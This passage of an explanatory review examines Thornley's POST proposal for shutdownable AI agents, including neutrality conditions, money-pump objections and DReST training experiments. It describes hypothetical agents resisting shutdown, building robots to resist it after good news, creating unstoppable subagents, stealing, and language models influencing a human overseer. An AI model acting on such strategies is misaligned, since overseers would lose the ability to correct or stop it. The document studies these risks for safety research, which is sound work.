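This kind of reasoning can go badly wrong. In a case Thornley takes from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the owner returns to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, she would rather not have paid. She should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that the owner prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one, whereas a POST agent does not prefer a longer run with two paperclips to a shorter run with one.

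Real agents usually have more than two options. Thornley therefore adds Maximality, which requires an agent to rule out any option if it prefers another available one, and to choose at random among the rest. If every way of resisting is worse, in the sense neutrality requires, than some way of allowing shutdown, the agent never resists. Thornley thinks this almost always holds, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could spend on its goals.

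### Neutrality+

Neutrality alone leaves too many choices open for an agent to be useful. Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. The first option is better if the agent shuts down early and the second is better if it doesn't, so neutrality does not determine which one the agent picks, even if the chance of early shutdown is only 1 per cent.

Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, settles the choice. The agent calculates each option's expected utility at each length, then adds the results without weighting them by the lengths' probabilities. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the paperclip case, Allow scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Resist scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent chooses Allow.

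To derive this from neutrality, Thornley assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility among lotteries of any single length, that its preferences are transitive, and that it is indifferent to swapping one part of a lottery for another it likes equally. The proof moves utility between lengths in ways that leave the agent indifferent. Suppose the investment is worth 0 at the short length and 3 at the long one, written (0, 3). By neutrality, the agent prefers it to a slightly worse lottery, (0, 2.8), in which both lengths are equally likely. Moving 1.2 units from the long length to the short one gives (1.2, 1.6), which the agent likes exactly as much as (0, 2.8). This is better at both lengths than taking the money now, (1, 1), so by transitivity the agent prefers to invest.

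Designers can make a dollar count for less at trajectory lengths they consider unlikely, which works like giving the agent probabilities that its actions cannot change. The agent then behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it cannot affect when it will shut down, even though its actual beliefs can be accurate. This improves on Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which act as if they will never be shut down and so invest in projects that they will almost certainly be shut down before finishing.

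Neutrality+ also makes the agent's preferences complete over same-length lotteries, which Thornley argues are the only options it faces in deployment. The incompleteness matters in training, where the agent learns to choose at random between options of different lengths. In deployment, a small advantage can still break a tie, as in the 2015 paper, but a change in the probability of shutdown no longer can. If resisting shutdown takes even slightly more resources than allowing it and brings no other benefit, the agent allows it.

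Resisting shutdown can sometimes benefit an agent in other ways. For example, a paperclip maximizer might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

Suppose that surviving an attempt to resist shutdown would be evidence that the agent is powerful, so that it would then expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Allow is still better if the agent runs for one timestep, but resisting is now better if it runs for two, so neutrality no longer rules out resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, a feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of running for two timesteps only from 0.1 to 0.1001.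 But with equal weights, a Neutrality+ agent would definitely make that attempt, because the attempt scores 11 and Allow scores 4. Thornley's reply therefore depends on feeble resistance failing and on the agent drawing the conclusions he expects about its own power.

### Whether others could exploit the agent

A standard argument against incomplete preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose the fact-finding agent starts with a long run that will yield five facts. Someone offers to swap it for a short run, and the agent, having no preference between them, may accept. It may then swap the short run for a long one that yields four facts, one fewer than it started with. An agent that foresees such losses might complete its preferences to avoid them, and a POST agent that did so could start to care when it shuts down.

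John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that preferential gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies, which means choosing a plan when a better one is available. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) disputes this. Petersen distinguishes between money pumps that force an agent to lose and those that only permit it to. If the agent's preferences contain no cycles, nobody can force it to lose in a series of choices without uncertainty, even if it never looks ahead. To avoid the pumps that permit a loss, it needs a rule for choosing between acceptable plans. Under Petersen's rule, the agent avoids any plan that is worse than another acceptable plan available earlier. The fact-finding agent could still take the short run, but it would then refuse the long run with four facts because it could have kept the one with five. Petersen proves that the rule also prevents such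 losses under uncertainty, provided the agent plans by working backwards from the end.

If past options constrain each new choice, the agent might come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. For example, a mule that cannot compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but its choice of hay was still arbitrary. When unexpected options appear, the agent can come to act as if some gaps in its preferences had closed, but Petersen proves a limit on how many.

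Wentworth, commenting on Petersen's post, was unconvinced. As he understood the rule, an agent with a preferential gap between its button being pressed and staying unpressed would pick one plan at the start and then pursue it as if its preferences were complete. If it picked the plan that kept the button unpressed, it would actively stop its operators from pressing it. They would take little comfort in knowing that the agent could just as easily have picked the other plan. Neutrality answers this worry better than Petersen's theorems do, because a neutral agent won't give anything up to keep its button unpressed.

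Thornley relies on resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. An agent that decides at the start not to end up with four facts when it could have five can simply refuse the second trade. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets past events affect the agent's preferences between its current options. Thornley replies that a designer needs to know only whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can. This answers the charge of irrationality well, but it gives developers another disposition to train. He also concedes that neutral agents violate Independence, another standard condition on rational preference, and that this exposes them to different money pumps. An agent might respond by changing its preferences in a way that leads it to resist shutdown, though he expects such changes to be difficult, resource-intensive and usually easy for people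 to notice.

### Incomplete preferences in the human

Another recent argument for incomplete preferences concerns the human's preferences. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility and learns about it from her choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may then switch it off. They assume utilitarianism, expected-utility maximization and Bayesian reasoning, and that she reports her preferences honestly. If she has two competing aims and must rank options she finds incomparable, she may answer differently on different occasions. She then looks error-prone to the robot, and if it is certain about her utility, it will never defer to her. If she is rational and can say that the options are incomparable, no other action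 is ever strictly better than deferring to her. If she does make mistakes, a robot that is certain about her utility still has no reason to defer.

For the shutdown button, Benavoli and colleagues rank obedience to the shutdown instruction above every other goal, so no amount of task success can outweigh it. This meets their requirements that the robot neither block nor cause shutdown against the human's wishes. But they label in advance which actions block or cause shutdown, and Thornley turned to POST because he doubted that developers could teach an agent to recognize all such actions.

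## How the incomplete-preference proposals fare on the 2015 requirements

Thornley aims for shutdownability, which is narrower than corrigibility. A shutdownable agent does not resist shutdown, but it need not accept other changes or repair broken safety measures. He argues that a simple target is easier to train, and that people who can shut an agent down can also retrain it. He defers to Rubi Hudson on the choice of target. In the 2024 post *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson also denies that corrigibility in subagents is "anti-natural", meaning roughly at odds with how capable agents reason.

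The narrower target does not require an agent to repair a jammed shutdown button. The repair takes effort and changes little except the chance of shutdown, so a neutral agent would leave the button jammed unless its other goals favoured fixing it. The five desiderata do not require such repairs either.

### Shutting down on command

Desideratum 1 is that the agent has an incentive to shut down once someone presses the button. POST doesn't provide this incentive, because it concerns only when shutdown happens. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the moment the agent receives a particular signal, and in his examples every trajectory ends there. In a real machine, something else has to make the agent stop, such as separate training or code that halts it. If the agent valued paperclips made after the signal, it would have a reason to disable that code, since ignoring the signal doesn't change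 when it arrived. Developers would therefore need to keep the code out of the agent's reach or ensure that the agent's preferences don't extend past the signal.

The definition does solve another problem, which is how to give a neutral agent a reason to avoid damage. Such an agent gives up nothing to delay shutdown, but being wrecked by a car does not count as shutdown, because the car does not send the signal. In Thornley's example, a litter-collecting robot will receive the signal at the fifth timestep whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has a 50 per cent chance of earning 4 units of utility, one at each earlier timestep, and a 50 per cent chance of earning nothing, so its expected utility is 2. If it waits one timestep for the road to clear, it will certainly earn 3, so it waits.

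The drawback is that, under this definition, an operator who cuts the power without sending the signal is disabling the agent rather than shutting it down, and a neutral agent may spend resources to prevent that. Thornley's advice to have several independent ways to shut an agent down therefore works only if the agent has learned to treat all of them as shutdown.

### Leaving the button alone

Desiderata 2 and 3 require that the agent have no incentive to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Neutrality meets this requirement when the agent would have to give something up to interfere and would gain no other benefit. It also deals with Soares and colleagues' worry that an agent might stage an emergency to get itself shut down, because a neutral agent won't give anything up to bring its shutdown forward.

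Thornley admits two kinds of exception. An agent might resist shutdown by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button. This arguably doesn't violate Desideratum 2, which restricts incentives, because the agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. An agent that would take its own survival as evidence of power might also resist shutdown, and this does violate Desideratum 2 because the agent resists on purpose.

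Besides arguing that such resistance would be feeble, Thornley points out that an agent that allows shutdown and keeps running also gets the good news that people are willing to let it work. He expects this to matter more, because agents will probably be less certain about people than about their own power. He adds that both kinds of evidence become less important as the agent learns more, while resisting still uses up resources. People can also give agents more reason not to resist, for example by refusing to trade with those that do, or by training an aversion to resistance, which helps even if it is weak and patchy. These measures are more reassuring than predictions about what an agent will believe, because developers can carry them out.

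### Managing the news

Neutral agents still manage the news, as the 2015 agent did when it built an arm to press its shutdown button if a coin toss went badly. In Thornley's version, an agent that earns money for its user will get either good or bad news, with equal probability. It earns $2 in total over the first two timesteps. After bad news, it earns nothing more and shuts down late. After good news, it will probably shut down early, but if it doesn't, it earns another $3. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the news is good.

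| | Bad news, late shutdown: $2 | Good news, early shutdown: $2 | Good news, late shutdown: $5 | Expected total given late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Robot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

Without the robot, the expected total given late shutdown is (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6, or $2.50. With the robot, it is (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9, or $3.33. The expected total rises because late shutdown becomes stronger evidence of good news, even though the robot cannot make good news more likely. Early shutdown yields $2 either way. Building the robot is therefore better given late shutdown and no worse given early shutdown, so a neutral agent builds it.

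If the robot costs $1, the expected total falls to $2.33 given late shutdown and to $1 given early shutdown. Both totals are now lower than they would be without the robot, so the agent doesn't build it. A Neutrality+ agent that weights the two lengths equally will build the robot only if it costs less than about 42 cents. Whether the agent meets Desideratum 2 depends on the robot's price. The fixed payoff in the 2015 paper had a similar weakness, and here too a more capable agent will presumably find cheaper methods.

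Thornley expects little trouble in practice. The agent has to commit itself before the news arrives, because resisting afterwards would use resources, and a neutral agent would refuse to use resources on that. Commitments also use resources, and the agent will choose the kind that uses the fewest, which he thinks will usually be easy to notice. In his example, the agent can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1 per cent chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99 per cent chance. A neutral agent builds it openly because that is cheaper, even though people will then almost certainly shut the agent down.

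This reply works only if people shut the agent down when they discover the robot. If they confiscate the robot and let the agent carry on, discovery lowers how well the agent can expect to do at a given trajectory length, so the agent has a reason to use resources to keep the robot secret.

Where secret commitments are easiest to make, Thornley expects the agent to arrange its own immediate shutdown after all but the very best news. He considers this fairly benign. It is better than resistance, but it violates Desideratum 3, and an agent that shuts down after ordinary news is not very useful. POST does worse here than Armstrong's own version of utility indifference, which seems to remove the incentive for such commitments.

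### Subagents

Desideratum 4 is that subagents and successors should obey shutdown commands too. Thornley argues mainly that a neutral agent would find it easier to make neutral helpers than capable non-neutral ones. It can copy its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the copies will also be neutral. To make a capable helper that isn't neutral, it would have to change those parameters without damaging the helper's abilities. That would probably require a training process, and the agent would then face its own alignment problem, since the new agent might not share its goals. Thornley also thinks that people could watch for agents making non-neutral agents more easily than they could watch for every possible form of resistance.

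Copying may not be enough, because POST concerns the length of an agent's own trajectory, so one copy can still have preferences about when another copy shuts down. If both make paperclips, the first may use resources to keep the second running, because that means more paperclips however long the first one runs. Developers might avoid this by having one signal shut down all the copies and training the agents to treat it as a signal for all of them. An agent could also get help without copying or training anything, by giving work to an existing model that nobody has trained to be neutral.

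Thornley claims an advantage here over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. A Neutrality+ agent does take early shutdown into account. In the construction software example where utility indifference fails, a Neutrality+ agent with equal weights scores the quick version at 10 − 1000 = −990 and the careful version at 9.99 + 0 = 9.99, so it writes the careful version.

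The result depends on the −1000 for machines that ignore the button, which comes from U_S, not POST. If the agent instead cares only about how much gets built before its own shutdown, the two versions tie when shutdown comes early, and the quick one is better when it comes late. If the agent also cares about what gets built afterwards, machines that ignore the button are better whether shutdown comes early or late, and neutrality requires the agent to choose them. A Neutrality+ agent therefore has an incentive to keep its subagents stoppable only if its other preferences provide one. This is a serious gap, because POST is supposed to work even when those preferences are misaligned.

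### Pursuing goals well

Desideratum 5 requires the agent to otherwise maximize U_N. A Neutrality+ agent can still make long-term investments. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that she can't change her chance of dying at any moment. She would still save money and start long projects if she thought an early death unlikely.

A neutral agent might also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, it has a 99 per cent chance of staying on and earning another $100. If it steals, that chance is 1 per cent. The threat of shutdown would deter an ordinary maximizer from stealing, because the expected total is $100 for working and only $3 for stealing. It doesn't deter a neutral agent, because stealing earns more both if the agent shuts down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it stays on ($102 rather than $101).

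Thornley replies that any agent short of full alignment will sometimes make choices people dislike, and that this one at least lets them shut it down and retrain it to care about avoiding illegal actions. If stealing at the first timestep is worth 0 instead of 2, the agent chooses to work. Developers would need to get only POST right on the first critical attempt, and could correct the agent's other preferences afterwards. This is attractive when mistakes are as small as a $2 theft, but retraining cannot undo a disaster, and a neutral agent will not hold back from causing one merely because people would shut it down afterwards.

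Thorstad objects that a neutral agent also gives up the benefits of running for longer. He compares it to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying makes jail less likely. In his example, an agent has two timesteps to collect coins, but pressing a button gives it three more, enough to collect both available coins. An ordinary agent presses the button. An agent trained to satisfy POST presses it only half the time, even if the extra time would let it collect a thousand more coins. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax, and doubts that the evidence of shutdown resistance justifies it.

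Thornley's account of deployment partly answers this objection. Outside training, every option leaves some chance of each possible run length, so a Neutrality+ agent does not choose at random between a short run and a long one. But it still won't sacrifice anything to run longer, however much good it could do with the extra time. This limitation is hard to avoid, because an agent that makes sacrifices to keep working whenever its work is valuable will also make them to avoid shutdown. The limitation matters less if users decide how long their agents run than if agents have to secure the time themselves.

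### How DReST trains agents

"Corrigibility" looked for a utility function but offered no method of giving it to an agent. Thornley proposes a training method, DReST, for giving agents POST. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. If the agent can always tell what situation it is in, some fixed choice in each situation is always optimal, so ordinary training can easily produce an agent that always picks the same trajectory length. DReST makes random choice between lengths optimal by lowering the reward for repeating a length and hiding the agent's earlier choices from it.

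The agent plays a series of short rounds, called mini-episodes, in environments that look identical to it. In the *i*th round, the reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is:

r(c) = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose its current trajectory length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most coin value it could collect at the chosen length. Dividing by *m* stops longer trajectories from earning more reward just because they offer more coins. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of its first two rounds. In the third, choosing the long one again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while switching to the short one multiplies it by about 1.11. Because the agent cannot remember what it chose before, it can't simply alternate, and does best by choosing each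 length with equal probability.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proved that any policy that maximizes expected DReST reward over more than one round also gets the highest possible score on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σₗ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σₗ Pr(L = l) · E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

L is the trajectory length and C is the value of the coins collected. With two possible lengths, the Neutrality score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The Usefulness score is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. An agent that collects a coin worth 2 on a short run scores 1 if it could not have collected more in that time, even if a longer run would have yielded 4.

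### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on simple agents in gridworlds, small mazes containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, agents trained with an ordinary reward function almost always pressed the button and scored about 0.20 on Neutrality and 0.94 on Usefulness. After the same number of rounds, DReST agents scored 0.99 and 0.90. The developers of an advanced agent may not know the right value of *m*, so Thornley and colleagues also tried leaving it out. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the coin available at one length was worth no more than ten times the coin at the other. A score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length about 89 per cent of the time. They argue that even this much randomness should lead to neutrality in deployment, since an agent willing to choose between lengths at random, even with unequal odds,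 would be foolish to give anything up to make the odds more unequal.

These agents learned each maze separately, but in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. On the new gridworlds, DReST agents scored higher on Usefulness than ordinary agents, by 11 per cent when trained with the algorithm PPO and by 18 per cent with A2C. Their Neutrality scores were about 0.75 and 0.77, against 0 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the gridworlds they had trained on, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting their training too closely. The higher Usefulness scores count against the worry that DReST makes agents worse at collecting coins in a run of a given length. They don't answer Thorstad's objection, because Usefulness leaves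 out what an agent loses by choosing a shorter run.

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. It scored 1.0 on Usefulness and 0.97 on Neutrality, choosing the best long option in 436 of 1,000 test cases and the best short one in the other 564. They then offered models a chance to influence a human overseer. Doing so would reduce oversight and raise the expected reward but lower the reward at each length. A neutral agent would never do this, but the DReST model did it 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a model with ordinary training.

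A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests neutrality more directly, using two larger language models and tasks such as drafting a speech for a mayor. A model could accept a lower score at each length to get a better chance of running longer. DReST reduced the average probability of accepting the lower score from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also nearly eliminated cases in which this was the model's most likely choice. Since the models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, this is good evidence that training for POST can generalize towards neutrality. But a model that picked its answers according to these probabilities would still accept a lower score to influence its shutdown in roughly a quarter of cases. Llama also learned something broader than neutrality, because it became less likely to influence shutdown even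 when doing so would have improved its work at every length.

All the language-model tests were multiple-choice questions that set out the consequences of each option. They did not test whether a model would look for its own ways to resist, build unstoppable subagents or commit itself before news arrives. They also did not test Desideratum 1, whether an agent halts when told to mid-task. ShutdownMod, which Thornley helped Biyani and colleagues develop, could test this.

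The studies also don't show whether a badly misaligned agent, the kind POST is meant for, would still satisfy it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training agents to satisfy POST robustly might be as hard as aligning them with human preferences, which would make POST a poor safeguard against failed alignment. Thornley expects it to be easier, partly because developers can easily observe which length an agent chooses. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.
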